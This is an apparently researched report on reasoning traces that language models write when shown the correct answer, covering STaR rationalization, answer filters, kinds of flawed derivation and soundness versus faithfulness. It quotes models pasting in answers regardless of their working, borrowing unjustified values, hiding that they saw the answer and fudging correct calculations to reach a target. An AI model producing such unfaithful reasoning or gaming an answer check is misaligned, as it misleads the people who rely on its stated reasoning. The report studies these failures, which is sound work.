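# Correct answers with flawed derivations in reasoning traces written from a known answer

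## How traces are written from a known answer, and what makes a derivation flawed

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between a problem and its final answer. Developers train models on large collections of these traces. Many problems have known answers, but few come with worked reasoning, so developers sometimes give a model a problem with its correct answer and ask it to write the reasoning in between. They usually check the trace by comparing its final answer with the known one. A trace can pass this check without deriving anything, because the model that wrote it could copy the answer from its prompt.

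Suppose five people meet, and each shakes hands once with each of the others. How many handshakes take place? The answer is 10.

A sound derivation multiplies the five people by the four hands each one shakes to get 5 × 4 = 20, then halves the total because it counts every handshake twice, which gives 20 / 2 = 10. A flawed derivation might count only each person's handshakes with the neighbours on the left and right, which gives 5 × 2 = 10. It makes two mistakes that happen to cancel, since it counts two handshakes per person instead of four and doesn't halve the total. For six people, the same method gives 12, but the correct number is 15. Mathematicians call a correct result from bad working a howler. The standard example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

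A *sound derivation* is a trace whose steps are true and together justify the answer. A *flawed derivation* also ends at the correct answer, but it contains a false step, an unjustified leap or steps that do not support the conclusion. Two other terms describe how a trace was produced. A model generates an *answer-conditioned trace* while the correct answer is visible to it, and an *answer-blind trace* from the problem alone. Under these definitions, either kind of trace can be sound or flawed, so either handshake derivation could have come from a writer who knew the answer or from one who did not.

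### The STaR procedure

The best-known recipe for answer-conditioned traces comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The procedure needs a pretrained language model, a set of problems with answers but no reasoning, and a handful of worked examples (ten, say) that go into the prompt to show the model what a trace looks like. Zelikman and colleagues ran it with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, on addition, on grade-school word problems and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each. Their pseudocode has eight lines, which amount to this:

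1. Copy the pretrained model. The copy writes the traces in the opening round.
2. Start a round. Rounds continue until performance levels off.
3. The current model attempts every problem with no answer in view, writing a trace and then an answer.
4. The current model writes another trace for each problem, now with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. This step is *rationalization*.
5. From the unaided attempts, keep each trace whose answer equals the reference answer.
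6. From the hinted attempts, keep a trace only if the model failed that problem unaided and its hinted answer equals the reference answer.
7. Fine-tune the original pretrained model, not the latest one, on everything kept in lines 5 and 6. The fresh start is there to avoid overfitting.
8. Return to line 2 with the newly trained model as the writer.

As written, line 4 gives hints for every problem, and line 6 discards the hinted traces for problems the model had already solved. The paper's text describes an equivalent method that uses less compute by giving hints only for the problems the model failed to solve.

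Rationalization is used because a model that trains only on its own successes gets no signal from the problems it fails, and after some rounds it stops solving new ones. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint produces traces for the failed problems. Every answer-conditioned trace in the training set is therefore for a problem that the same model had just got wrong.

The most important detail for flawed derivations is that Zelikman and colleagues remove the hint when they save a hinted trace for training. In one prompt example, which asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint is the tag CORRECT on the option "grocery cart". In the addition task, it is the sum itself, placed before the working. They save the trace with the plain problem, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Each record contains only the problem, trace and answer, with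 no field showing whether the trace was hinted. Hinted traces therefore look like unaided reasoning to anyone who reads the data set, and the model trains on both kinds in the same form.

The model samples unaided traces from p(r | x), its distribution over traces r given a problem x, and hinted traces from p(r | x, y), where y is the correct answer. Fine-tuning then trains the model to produce both kinds from x alone.

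On CommonsenseQA, the final model trained on traces for 86.7% of the training questions. Unaided attempts supplied 78.2 points of that, and rationalization, which uses the hint, supplied 8.5, or about one trace in ten. On the word problems, rationalization supplied 0.5 points out of 28.7, or fewer than one trace in fifty. The model therefore wrote most of what people call STaR data without seeing the answer, so findings about STaR-trained models are only in small part about rationalization.

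All the kept traces passed the *answer filter*, the rule that keeps a trace if its final answer matches the reference answer. Lines 5 and 6 both apply it. The condition is ŷ = y, where ŷ is the model's answer, so the filter ignores the steps in the trace. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to incorrect ones. They counted it as an advantage that nobody has to check new traces for correctness, and named the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem for tasks where guessing often succeeds. An appendix to the paper lists bad rationales that ended in correct answers.

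The same paper describes the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A sampled trace r̂ with answer ŷ then contributes 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) to the model's update. This term is zero unless the answer is correct, in which case the update makes the whole trace more probable, including any flawed steps.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, points out that outcome labels check only endpoints. It adds that rule-based checkers can reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference but differs in form. If the reference answer is "10", a filter can therefore discard a sound derivation that ends in "ten" and keep a flawed one that ends in "10".

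### Other uses of a known answer

The broader practice of producing training traces from pairs of questions and known answers is now called *reverse chain-of-thought generation*. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write P(R | Q, A) for sampling a trace given both the question and the answer, and P(R | Q) for sampling it given only the question. They object that a student model learns from traces written with the answer available but has to reason without it. The "answer" in their experiments is a full written response to a user's query, which gives the writer of the trace much more information than a single number would.

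Some reinforcement learning methods use this idea for problems that the model keeps failing to solve unaided. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, add hints to the prompt only when every attempt at a problem was wrong, and adjust the update so that it improves the model for prompts without hints. The method in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise has the model write responses with reference material in its prompt, then trains it to give those responses when the prompt contains only the problem.

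In on-policy self-distillation, which *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines and tries to improve, the student instead writes its trace without seeing the answer. A teacher built from the same base model, with a reference solution in its prompt, then supplies a target distribution for every next token, so only the teacher's guidance depends on the answer.

Traces are also written from known answers to reconstruct reasoning that a developer keeps hidden, using the answers and summaries it publishes. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had prompted Anthropic's model Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed responses. Such a reconstruction is an answer-conditioned trace because it is a new text written to fit a known response, whatever reasoning originally produced that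 response.

### Four kinds of flaw

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria researchers use to grade individual steps, found the vocabulary highly unstandardized, and grouped the criteria under four headings: groundedness (is the step true to the problem as given?), validity (is it free of error, or does it follow from earlier steps?), coherence (have the earlier steps supplied what it needs?) and utility (does it help to reach the answer?). These headings apply to any trace. For traces that already have the right answer, it is easier to work with four kinds of flaw instead, all of which can occur in a solution to the handshake problem.

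The plainest flaw is a *false step*. "Each person shakes hands with two neighbours" contradicts the problem, in which everyone shakes hands with everyone else, so in Lee and Hockenmaier's terms it lacks groundedness. If the trace had started from 5 × 4 and written 25, the step would have been invalid instead. The answer can still be correct after a false step if a later error cancels it, if the rest of the trace doesn't use it, or if the step happens to give a true result, as with the crossed-out sixes. A writer who can see the answer can also disregard the working and copy the answer.

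*Missing justification* is harder to define. In "Five people make ten pairs, so there are ten handshakes," every word is true and the conclusion follows, but the number of pairs, which was the whole problem, is stated without being derived. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trace that continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing before it explains where 42 came from. They class this as a failure of coherence, not validity, because the missing value might well be deducible from earlier steps. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that score individual steps, has a wider category of missing conditions or prerequisites that also includes absent premises and assumptions.

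How much a trace may skip depends on who is reading. A mathematician would let the ten pairs pass, but a primary-school teacher would not. Lee and Hockenmaier acknowledge that judgments of coherence are subjective. In their example, one group of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another group marked it as unnecessary. Any figure for the *flawed share*, the proportion of correct-answer traces that are flawed derivations, therefore means little without the definition of flaw used.

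Shen and colleagues give one such figure, covering only missing justification, for traces written with the answer in view. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the 60 problems from two editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), first without help and then with a worked reference solution and its final answer in the prompt. A second language model checked for "unresolved reference borrowing", in which a response takes a necessary intermediate result, or the answer itself, from the reference and never derives or verifies it.

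| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, problem alone | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| Correct answers, reference solution in view | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Same, after excluding unresolved borrowing | 75.8% | 73.3% |

The excluded responses amount to roughly a quarter of the correct ones in each year. In one excluded response, the model wrote "But why 56?" about a count in the reference solution, did not work out a reason for it, and then wrote "I can accept this."

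These numbers call for some caution because the sample of problems is small and a language model did the judging. The writer also had a complete solution, whereas STaR's hint is only the answer. A bare answer offers fewer intermediate results to borrow but also less help in finding a real argument, so the share could be higher or lower with STaR's hint. The measure also ignores false steps, so responses outside the excluded quarter may still be unsound. Still, the reference raised the score by about 27 and 31 points, and the exclusion lowered it by 23 and 25. If Shen and colleagues had applied an answer filter to these traces, it would have kept nearly all of them.

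A step can be *true but irrelevant*, as in "Five people have ten hands between them, so there are ten handshakes." Both counts are correct, but the second does not follow from the first, since six people have twelve hands and exchange fifteen handshakes. In the survey's terms, this is a failure of utility. An irrelevant step makes a derivation flawed only when the answer depends on it; a proof with a brief digression is untidy but sound.

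A *circular step* uses the conclusion to establish the conclusion. An example is "There are ten handshakes. Each one involves two hands, which makes 20, and since every handshake uses two of them, there are 20 / 2 = 10." This ends with the same line as the sound derivation given at the start, and differs only in getting the 20 from the answer. *PRMBench* defines circularity as a chain that starts at some step, passes through others and returns to the first, and classes it as a form of redundancy. That seems too mild for answer-conditioned traces, because when the loop begins and ends at the answer, removing the redundant part leaves no argument.

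### Soundness and faithfulness

All of these flaws concern *validity*, which is whether the steps justify the answer. A separate property, *faithfulness*, is whether the steps report how the model actually reached the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend that evaluators treat the two as separate targets, because a trace can have either one without the other. For example, *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the text of a trace may be a valid proof without corresponding to the computation that the model performed.

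Suppose a model sees the handshake problem along with the answer, 10. It looks for a way to reach 10, finds 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, and writes that the first person shakes four hands. The second has already met the first and shakes three more, the third shakes two more, the fourth shakes one more, and the fifth has already met everyone, so the total is 10. Every step is true, the steps together prove the result, and the method also works for six people, where 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. The derivation is therefore sound, even though the model worked backwards from the answer. It is still unfaithful if it implies that the model found the total by adding, because the model had the total before it found the sum.

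So knowing the answer does not by itself make a derivation flawed, and there is some evidence that it can help models. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the answers to 50 questions it had previously failed in eight attempts each. They report in *RAVR* that the model then wrote reasoning that a GPT-5 judge accepted for over half of the questions.

The opposite combination also occurs. The model that accepted 56 said it did so because the reference solution stated it. If that is why the number appears in the trace, the sentence reports the reason faithfully but does nothing to justify the number.

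*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small synthetic tasks, argues that even a fully consistent chain of steps does not let an observer tell step-by-step reasoning from explanation after the fact. It therefore defines faithfulness by intervention. If an intermediate step is replaced with a different one, the next step in a faithful chain follows the replacement and not the original problem. Checking whether a derivation is sound doesn't require access to the model, because a competent reader can judge it from the problem and the trace. An audit of a stored data set can therefore look for flawed derivations even when the model that wrote them is no longer available to test.

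Other papers use "faithfulness" and "soundness" differently from this report. Lee and Hockenmaier note that "faithfulness" most commonly means logical consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, which is closer to what this report calls soundness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* uses a consistency-based definition that counts a chain with an incorrect reasoning step and a correct solution as "unfaithful". This report would call that a flawed derivation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists "soundness" among four requirements an explanation must meet to be faithful to a model's computation.

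A trace can be sound and still teach a student model poorly. The sum 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 gives the student a method for solving the handshake problem without the answer, but in a harder problem, a trace written backward may open with a substitution that only someone who knew the answer would think to try. Peng and colleagues contend that students trained on such traces learn a linear, confident style of reasoning with little exploration, and that this style fails when they don't know the answer. If they are right, checking every step would remove the flawed derivations from a training set but would not fix this problem.

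## Theory: what knowing the answer does and does not select for

An answer filter removes bad reasoning only when that reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The share of kept traces that are flawed therefore depends on how easily the model can reach the correct answer without a sound derivation.

### The flawed share after an answer filter

Suppose a model attempts the same problem many times without seeing the answer. A fraction s of its attempts are sound, and these always end at the correct answer. The others are unsound, but each still has a probability g of ending at the correct answer through luck, cancelling errors or some shortcut. The filter keeps all the sound attempts, s, plus the lucky unsound ones, (1 − s)g. The flawed share of the traces it keeps is therefore

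(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

On a question with five options, a random guess gives g = 0.2. If the model reasons soundly in 600 of 1,000 attempts, it guesses correctly in 80 of the other 400, so 80 of the 680 kept traces are flawed, or 12%. If it reasons soundly in only 100, the filter keeps those and 180 correct guesses, and the flawed share is 64%. The table adds two cases, an open-ended question where a flawed argument reaches the right answer one time in a hundred, and a writer who can see the answer.

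| | s | g | Unsound before the filter | Flawed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options, easier problem | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% | 12% |
| Five options, harder problem | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% | 64% |
| Open-ended answer, harder problem | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| Answer visible, harder problem | 0.1 | near 1 | 90% | near 90% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a trace is unsound are (1 − s)/s, and the filter multiplies them by g. With five options, the filter divides the odds by five, and with g = 1 it leaves them unchanged.

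The number of options gives only a first estimate of g. Zelikman and colleagues write that chance accuracy on CommonsenseQA is about 20% "regardless of the quality of reasoning", and that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise it to about 30%. Increasing g from 20% to 30% would raise the flawed share on the harder problem from 64% to 73%.

Training can raise g much further. GPT-J scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, almost exactly chance, when it answered directly after a few examples. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, it scored 60.0%, still without writing any reasoning. A model with that ability could write almost any text before a correct answer. The final STaR model scored 72.5%. The formula implies that 9% of its correct traces were flawed if its unsound traces reached the right answer 20% of the time, and 57% if they did so 60% of the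 time. Nobody measured g for that model, so neither figure is an estimate of the flawed share, but its accuracy is consistent with both.

Showing the writer the answer pushes g towards 1 on every kind of problem, even open-ended ones where guessing would otherwise fail. Zelikman and colleagues noticed this in their addition task. When the model worked unaided, an incorrect scratchpad (the column-by-column working) was "extremely likely" to produce an incorrect sum. The link was weaker under rationalization, where the model was shown the answer, but they give no figures for the difference.

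The AIME test by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of g for a writer who can see a full reference solution. A response counts as unsound if its answer is wrong or if it borrows a result without deriving it. On the 2024 problems, 24.2% of responses were unsound, and nearly all of these had the right answer, which puts g at about 0.97. An answer filter would have lowered the unsound share to 23.6%. On the 2025 problems, g is about 0.94.

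So once the answer is visible, the flawed share is roughly 1 − s, where s is now the fraction of the model's hinted derivations that are sound. STaR applies rationalization to problems the model has just failed, and on most of these the model seldom reasons soundly without a hint. The hint would have to raise s considerably to make up for this.

### An argument that the answer improves the reasoning

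Lin and colleagues offer a proof that it does help. They define the utility of a trace z as the probability that the model gives the reference answer y* after writing z. Their symbol for this is s(z); the letter u avoids a clash with the sound fraction s:

u(z) = p(y* | x, z)

Let μ be the average of u(z) over traces written from the problem x alone. It equals the model's overall probability of answering correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of traces conditional on the answer:

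p(z | x, y*) = (u(z) / μ) · p(z | x)

Conditioning multiplies the probability of each trace by u(z)/μ. Traces with above-average utility become more common, and those with below-average utility become rarer. The new average utility is the mean of u(z)² divided by μ, which works out as

μ + Var(u) / μ

A variance can't be negative, so conditioning never lowers expected utility, and it raises it whenever traces differ in utility.

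For example, suppose half of a model's traces have utility 0.9 and half have 0.1, so that μ = 0.5. Conditioning multiplies the probability of the good half by 1.8 and of the bad half by 0.2. Good traces then make up 90% of the total, and average utility rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The variance formula gives the same result, since the variance is 0.16 and 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82.

Utility measures only how probable the trace makes the answer. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that conditioning makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely, as Lin and colleagues conclude. In the handshake problem, "It is well known that five people exchange ten handshakes" has a utility near 1, and so does the flawed derivation that counts only neighbours and gets 5 × 2 = 10. A careful derivation may score lower than either if the model sometimes makes a mistake in the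 last line.

Conditioning can even make sound derivations rarer. For example, if a model has memorized the answer to a problem, half its traces might derive the answer, with utility 0.7 because of occasional slips, and half might simply assert it, with utility 1. Conditioning would then raise average utility from 0.85 to 0.88, as the theorem requires, but reduce the proportion of sound derivations from 50% to 41%.

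What the argument needs is an extra premise. Let α be the average utility of sound traces and β that of unsound ones. After conditioning, the sound fraction is

sα / (sα + (1 − s)β)

This exceeds s exactly when α > β, meaning that sound reasoning leads to the answer more reliably than unsound reasoning. (The flawed-share formula is the case α = 1 and β = g.) Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explicitly assume this inequality. They call the assumption logical coherence and justify it by arguing that pretraining gives models strong logical priors. The assumption is reasonable on most problems for traces written without the answer, though it fails in the memorized example.

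In practice, Lin and colleagues rely on their prompt as well as the theorem. They tell the model not to "merely restate the final answer" and ask for intermediate steps, verification and any necessary backtracking. They also tell it to write as if it were seeing the problem for the first time and never to hint that it has seen the answer. Asking for steps may well improve the traces, but hiding the model's knowledge of the answer makes it harder for a reader to notice which steps depend on it.

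The reward in their training method reintroduces the original problem, because an assertion can earn it as easily as a derivation can. The reward for a trace written with the answer in view depends on how far the trace raises the log probability of the reference answer above the average for unaided traces, with negative values set to zero. A second term penalizes the model when these traces differ from what it would write unaided, which should discourage unusual shortcuts but not common ones.

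### Exact conditioning is the same as filtering

The distribution in the theorem has another description. Sample a trace from the problem alone, let the model give an answer, and keep the trace if the answer is correct. The probability of writing a particular trace z and then keeping it is p(z | x) · u(z). Dividing by μ, the overall rate at which traces survive, gives

(u(z) / μ) · p(z | x)

which is the distribution that Lin and colleagues derived. Exact conditioning on the answer therefore produces the same mix of traces as answer-blind sampling followed by an answer filter, with the same flawed share. For the harder five-option problem, both raise the sound fraction from 10% to 36%, and both leave 64% of the traces flawed.

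Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, build a training method called TRICE on this equivalence. They treat the trace as a hidden variable between question and answer, and want samples from its exact distribution given both. They can't draw these directly, so they have the current model propose a trace from the question alone. If the proposed trace reaches the right answer, it replaces the one stored for that question. Otherwise the old trace stays. A replacement takes 1/p(y | x) attempts on average, or about a thousand for a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts.

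TRICE uses hints only to fill the memory at the start. A hinted trace stays there until an unaided attempt succeeds, so hinted traces last longest on the hardest questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure sometimes produces correct answers for the wrong reasons, and they did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning. The "valid rationales" column in their results counts traces with correct answers.

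A hint is appealing because it can avoid the long wait by producing an acceptable trace at the first attempt. More sampling would eventually fill the same gap in the data, but the reasoning would be no better. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem soundly but reaches the right answer by accident in 1% of attempts. One attempt will probably miss the answer, but a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of reaching it at least once, and any trace that does will have flawed reasoning. As an alternative to rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues tried more sampling at higher temperatures, which make the model's word choices more random. They report that this substantially increased the likelihood of a correct answer despite incorrect reasoning.

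The equivalence also provides a baseline for judging hinted traces. Suppose the model makes one unaided attempt at each of 1,000 easier and 1,000 harder five-option problems. It gets 680 of the easier and 280 of the harder problems right, and the 1,040 failures go to rationalization. The next table shows what a STaR-style data set would contain if the hint worked as exact conditioning, and what it would contain if the model wrote its usual working and then put the correct answer at the end.

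| | Traces | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided successes | 960 | 260 | 27% |
| Hinted, exact conditioning | 1,040 | about 500 | 48% |
| Hinted, answer added to usual working | 1,040 | 776 | 75% |

The rise from 27% to 48% occurs because 720 of the 1,040 failed problems are harder ones, for which unaided sampling would give an equally bad mix. Only the rise from 48% to 75% comes from the hint. An auditor who compared hinted and unhinted traces in such a data set would attribute the whole difference to the hint. A fair comparison has to use the same problems for both.

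The 75% figure depends on the assumption that the model writes a new derivation after the hint. STaR decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at each step. If the hint did not change the derivation, the model would therefore repeat the one that had just failed, and all 1,040 traces would be flawed.

### Where a real writer departs from the baseline

A language model with the answer in its prompt continues the text rather than performing Bayesian conditioning on the answer, so its traces may be better or worse than exact conditioning would give. If flawed traces are more common than in the baseline, the excess must come from this difference.

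Phan and colleagues found an example of this when they tested an alternative to TRICE. They trained a second distribution, called a guide, to write traces given the answer. The procedure weights each trace that reaches the right answer by its probability under the unaided model divided by its probability under the guide. For a long trace, this weight is the product of many per-token ratios, most of them below 1, so short traces tended to get the highest weights. In some runs the traces shrank until they were empty.

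Careful tuning could prevent the shrinking, but then the guide wrote almost exactly what the unaided model would have written, errors included, until the final answer, where it copied in the correct one whether or not it fitted the working. In one run, Phan and colleagues measured the gap between the guide and the unaided model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities. The divergence was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning, which means a typical text was less than twice as probable under the guide as under the unaided model. Over the final-answer section it was about 42.5 nats, a typical ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁸. They concluded that the guide "was not 'reasoning backwards', just copying the correct answer".

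Exact conditioning would rarely produce a trace like that, because the unaided model rarely works out one answer and then states another. The guide's behaviour matches the 75% row of the table, where the working is as unsound as before and every answer is right. But this was a trained guide in one run, whereas STaR's writer is an ordinary model with a hint in its prompt. The result shows that pasting can happen, but gives little evidence of how often a prompted model does it. A visible answer can also affect the reasoning in subtler ways than pasting, and Peng and colleagues propose measures of that dependence at the level of words, the reasoning's path and probabilities.

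A prompted model could also do better than the baseline. Lin and colleagues suggest that an answer helps a learner notice an error and keep looking, stop once the reasoning is right, or work back to the conditions that the answer requires. Someone who knows that there are 10 handshakes will see that 20 is too high and may realize that the method counts each handshake twice. Exact conditioning can't make that kind of repair because it only changes how often the model's existing traces appear. A writer who used the answer as a check could therefore have a flawed share below 48% on the same problems. We can't tell from the mathematics which effect is larger.

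### Flawed traces over repeated rounds

The calculations so far assume a fixed model, but STaR trains a new model in each round. If the new model reasons better, flawed traces could become rarer even though the filter doesn't check the steps. Two theoretical papers argue that this happens for answer-blind traces.

Wen and colleagues study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. The result is the response's *advantage*, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. For large groups, the expected advantages are

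sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

If α > β, training on average favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that the fraction of traces with sound reasoning keeps rising, and that the gap α − β drives this increase.

These are averages over traces that reach the right answer and traces that miss it. An unsound trace with the right answer gets exactly the same advantage as a sound one, so the average for unsound reasoning is negative only because some unsound traces miss. Showing the model the answer removes most of those misses. With s = 0.1 and α = 1, raising β from 0.2 to 0.97 reduces the expected advantage of sound reasoning from 1.60 to 0.17 and moves that of unsound reasoning from −0.18 to −0.02. The difference between the two goes to zero as β approaches α.

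In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) analyse a version of STaR that leaves out rationalization to keep the mathematics manageable, so their theorems do not cover hinted traces. They assume that every trace has N steps, each step leads to one of M possible states, and each problem has one correct path. The training set contains one problem for each such path. They also assume that, after each round, the new model exactly reproduces the step frequencies in the filtered data, and that it chooses each step based only on the previous one, without access to the original problem (the *Markov property*).

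δ measures the model's skill at a step, from 0 for random guessing towards 1 for perfect accuracy. The correct next state has probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M, and the wrong states split the remaining probability equally.

Their smallest example has two problems, A and B, with two steps and two possible states at each step. A sound trace for A goes through A's intermediate state to A's answer. The only flawed trace for A that the filter keeps goes through B's intermediate state and then makes a second wrong move to A's answer, so the two errors cancel. With δ = 0.2, each step is correct 60% of the time, so 36% of attempts are sound and 16% are flawed but reach the correct answer. Flawed traces therefore make up 31% of the traces the filter keeps.

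Training on the kept traces changes δ to 2δ/(1 + δ²), or about 0.38. The flawed share falls to 16% in the next round, then to 4%, then to 0.2%. Chang and colleagues prove that this share goes to zero for any number of steps and states, provided the model starts above chance at every step, or exactly at chance at one step and above it at the others.

This works because problems share intermediate states. In the kept data, many sound traces of B go from B's state to B's answer, and fewer flawed traces of A go from that same state to A's answer. The model's next step doesn't depend on which problem it is working on, so it increasingly makes the more common move. Flawed traces of A then tend to end at B's answer, which is wrong for A, so the filter removes them.

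If two or more steps begin at chance, the theorem predicts no improvement. Hard problems, which STaR sends to rationalization, seem the most likely to contain several such steps. The theorem also excludes models that systematically prefer wrong steps. For such a model, starting the same calculation from δ = −0.2 gives a flawed share of 69%, which rises to 84% and then 96% over the next two rounds, while accuracy climbs towards 100%. The filter reinforces the misconception because the errors cancel more reliably each round.

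Chang and colleagues also ran the procedure on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, with tasks such as converting small numbers to binary. The proportion of incorrect traces in the training data fell over the rounds. To meet the algebra's assumptions, they reset the models' weights, trained them on traces with controlled noise, hid everything except the previous step and allowed only valid states as outputs. The experiments therefore support the algebra when its assumptions hold, but these conditions are far from those of a model writing ordinary text. Because the set of steps was fixed, the models also could not skip a step or argue in a circle.

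Chang and colleagues use the same two problems to show that the result changes without the Markov property, when the second step can depend on the original problem as well as the intermediate state. In the filtered data, every trace for A ends at A's answer, whichever state it passed through. After one round, the model has learned to finish A with the correct answer from either state. Every trace now passes the filter, so the training data stop changing. With δ = 0.2 at the start, accuracy on these problems reaches 100% and the flawed share stays at 31% in every later round.

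Real language models read the whole problem while they write. Chang and colleagues reply that models rely mostly on a few recent steps, so in practice they come close to the Markov property. That may be true of intermediate steps in long calculations, but it is less convincing for the final answer, which a model may have memorized along with the question. It is least convincing under rationalization, where the prompt includes the answer.

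## Readings of traces written with the answer in view

The traces have to be read because the mathematics does not settle whether a visible answer improves a model's reasoning or only its score. In an appendix to the STaR paper, Zelikman and colleagues describe six patterns of bad reasoning in traces from their CommonsenseQA experiments, all of which ended at the correct answer. They picked examples they found interesting and did not count how often each pattern occurred, so the appendix shows what kinds of bad reasoning can pass an answer filter but not what share of the traces that pass are flawed.

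### Six patterns in STaR's traces

One key pattern is *question implies answer*. The model turns the question into a requirement, asserts that its chosen option meets the requirement, and stops. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, it wrote "Learning about science would increase knowledge" and picked "increased knowledge". The statement is true, but learning about science could also lead to two other options on the list, "see things differently" and "appreciation of nature". When several options are plausible, the model needs to compare them, and it didn't do so here.

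*Begging the question* is a stronger and less common version. In one question, a singer catches his foot on a wire and has "a small what?" The trace is circular because it starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, then concludes that the answer is "stumble".

In the rare pattern called *exercise to the reader*, the model gives no reason for its answer. In one example, it restates a question about where people can gain knowledge outside school and texts, then writes "The answer is meeting (e)."

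*World state assertions* treat something the question leaves open as a known fact. In one question, a person's hand hurts after hitting a bottle, and the model has to predict what might happen to the bottle. It wrote "The bottle is broken" and chose "breaking". Zelikman and colleagues saw such claims about particular people or things especially early in training. They wanted general statements instead, like the statement that castles are places where kings feel safe.

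*Red herrings* are true statements that don't support the conclusion. In one question, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the model must say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded that the answer was "tree".

The last pattern, *hint short-cutting*, comes from runs in which some training examples still showed the hint. Zelikman and colleagues left those examples in so that the model would keep its ability to rationalize. The model seems to have learned that the final answer always matched the hint, whatever the reasoning said. In one question, Billy buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote "The airport is a place where people can wait for flights" and then "Therefore, the answer is train station (e)."

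The reference answer is partly responsible for the flaws in that trace. Elsewhere in the paper, Zelikman and colleagues cite the same question as an example of fundamental ambiguity and call its official answer surprising. The model's case for the airport was arguably better than any case for the train station. If a reference answer is arbitrary or wrong, no sound derivation of it exists, and every trace that the filter keeps for that question is flawed. Rationalization probably makes this worse, because it supplies hints for the questions that the model failed, and a capable model will fail badly labelled questions more often than well labelled ones.

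Hint short-cutting is the only one of the six patterns that the appendix ties to a visible answer. For the other five, it does not separate hinted traces from unaided ones, and the model wrote about nine in ten of the final training traces unaided. Another appendix shows the same patterns in traces from a version of STaR trained without rationalization, where no hint played any part. In one example, the model is asked what a man with a passion for winter mountains wanted to do, and it restates the question and answers "ski". In another, it is asked when man and mammoth could have met, and it writes that the Stone Age was a time when they would have been able to meet.

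The worked examples in the prompt may have contributed to these flaws. One asks where Sammy might go to be where the people were, and its reason is that populated areas "by definition, have a lot of people". This comes close to saying only that the question implies the answer, and the model copied the pattern. Another example, about a wife before her divorce, starts by calling for a feeling that would cause someone to get divorced. The model reused this opening where it made no sense. Asked what happens when I make a pig of myself at breakfast, it called for a feeling that would cause someone to overeat, wrote that people who feel full are likely to stop eating, and concluded "full stomach". The statement about feeling full counts against that answer, since a full stomach would prevent the overeating it is supposed to cause.

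So five of the six patterns could come from the prompt, the questions or the limits of a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021.

### When the known answer is wrong

The influence of a visible answer on a trace is easier to see when the answer is incorrect. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of schoolchildren's mistakes to test tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, a word problem and the wrong answer that a simulated student had reached. They also included the correct answer but told the model not to refer to it. The model had to write as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake and commits to it from the first sentence. It could not use expressions such as "wait" and "actually", but it could declare that no plausible mistake led to the wrong answer.

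The model often solved the problem correctly and then altered the result, a failure that Ikram and colleagues call *correct-then-fudge*. In one problem, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of the remainder at the last, which leaves her with five. The model worked backwards and found that she had 10 before the last house and 12 before the second. Those 12 were two-thirds of her original stock, so she started with 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. That is correct, but the target was 36. The model then wrote "Wait, that's not right" and reordered the calculation as 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, although the result is still 18.

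In a second example, the model correctly found that a package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6, a number that does not appear in the problem, to reach the target of 4.

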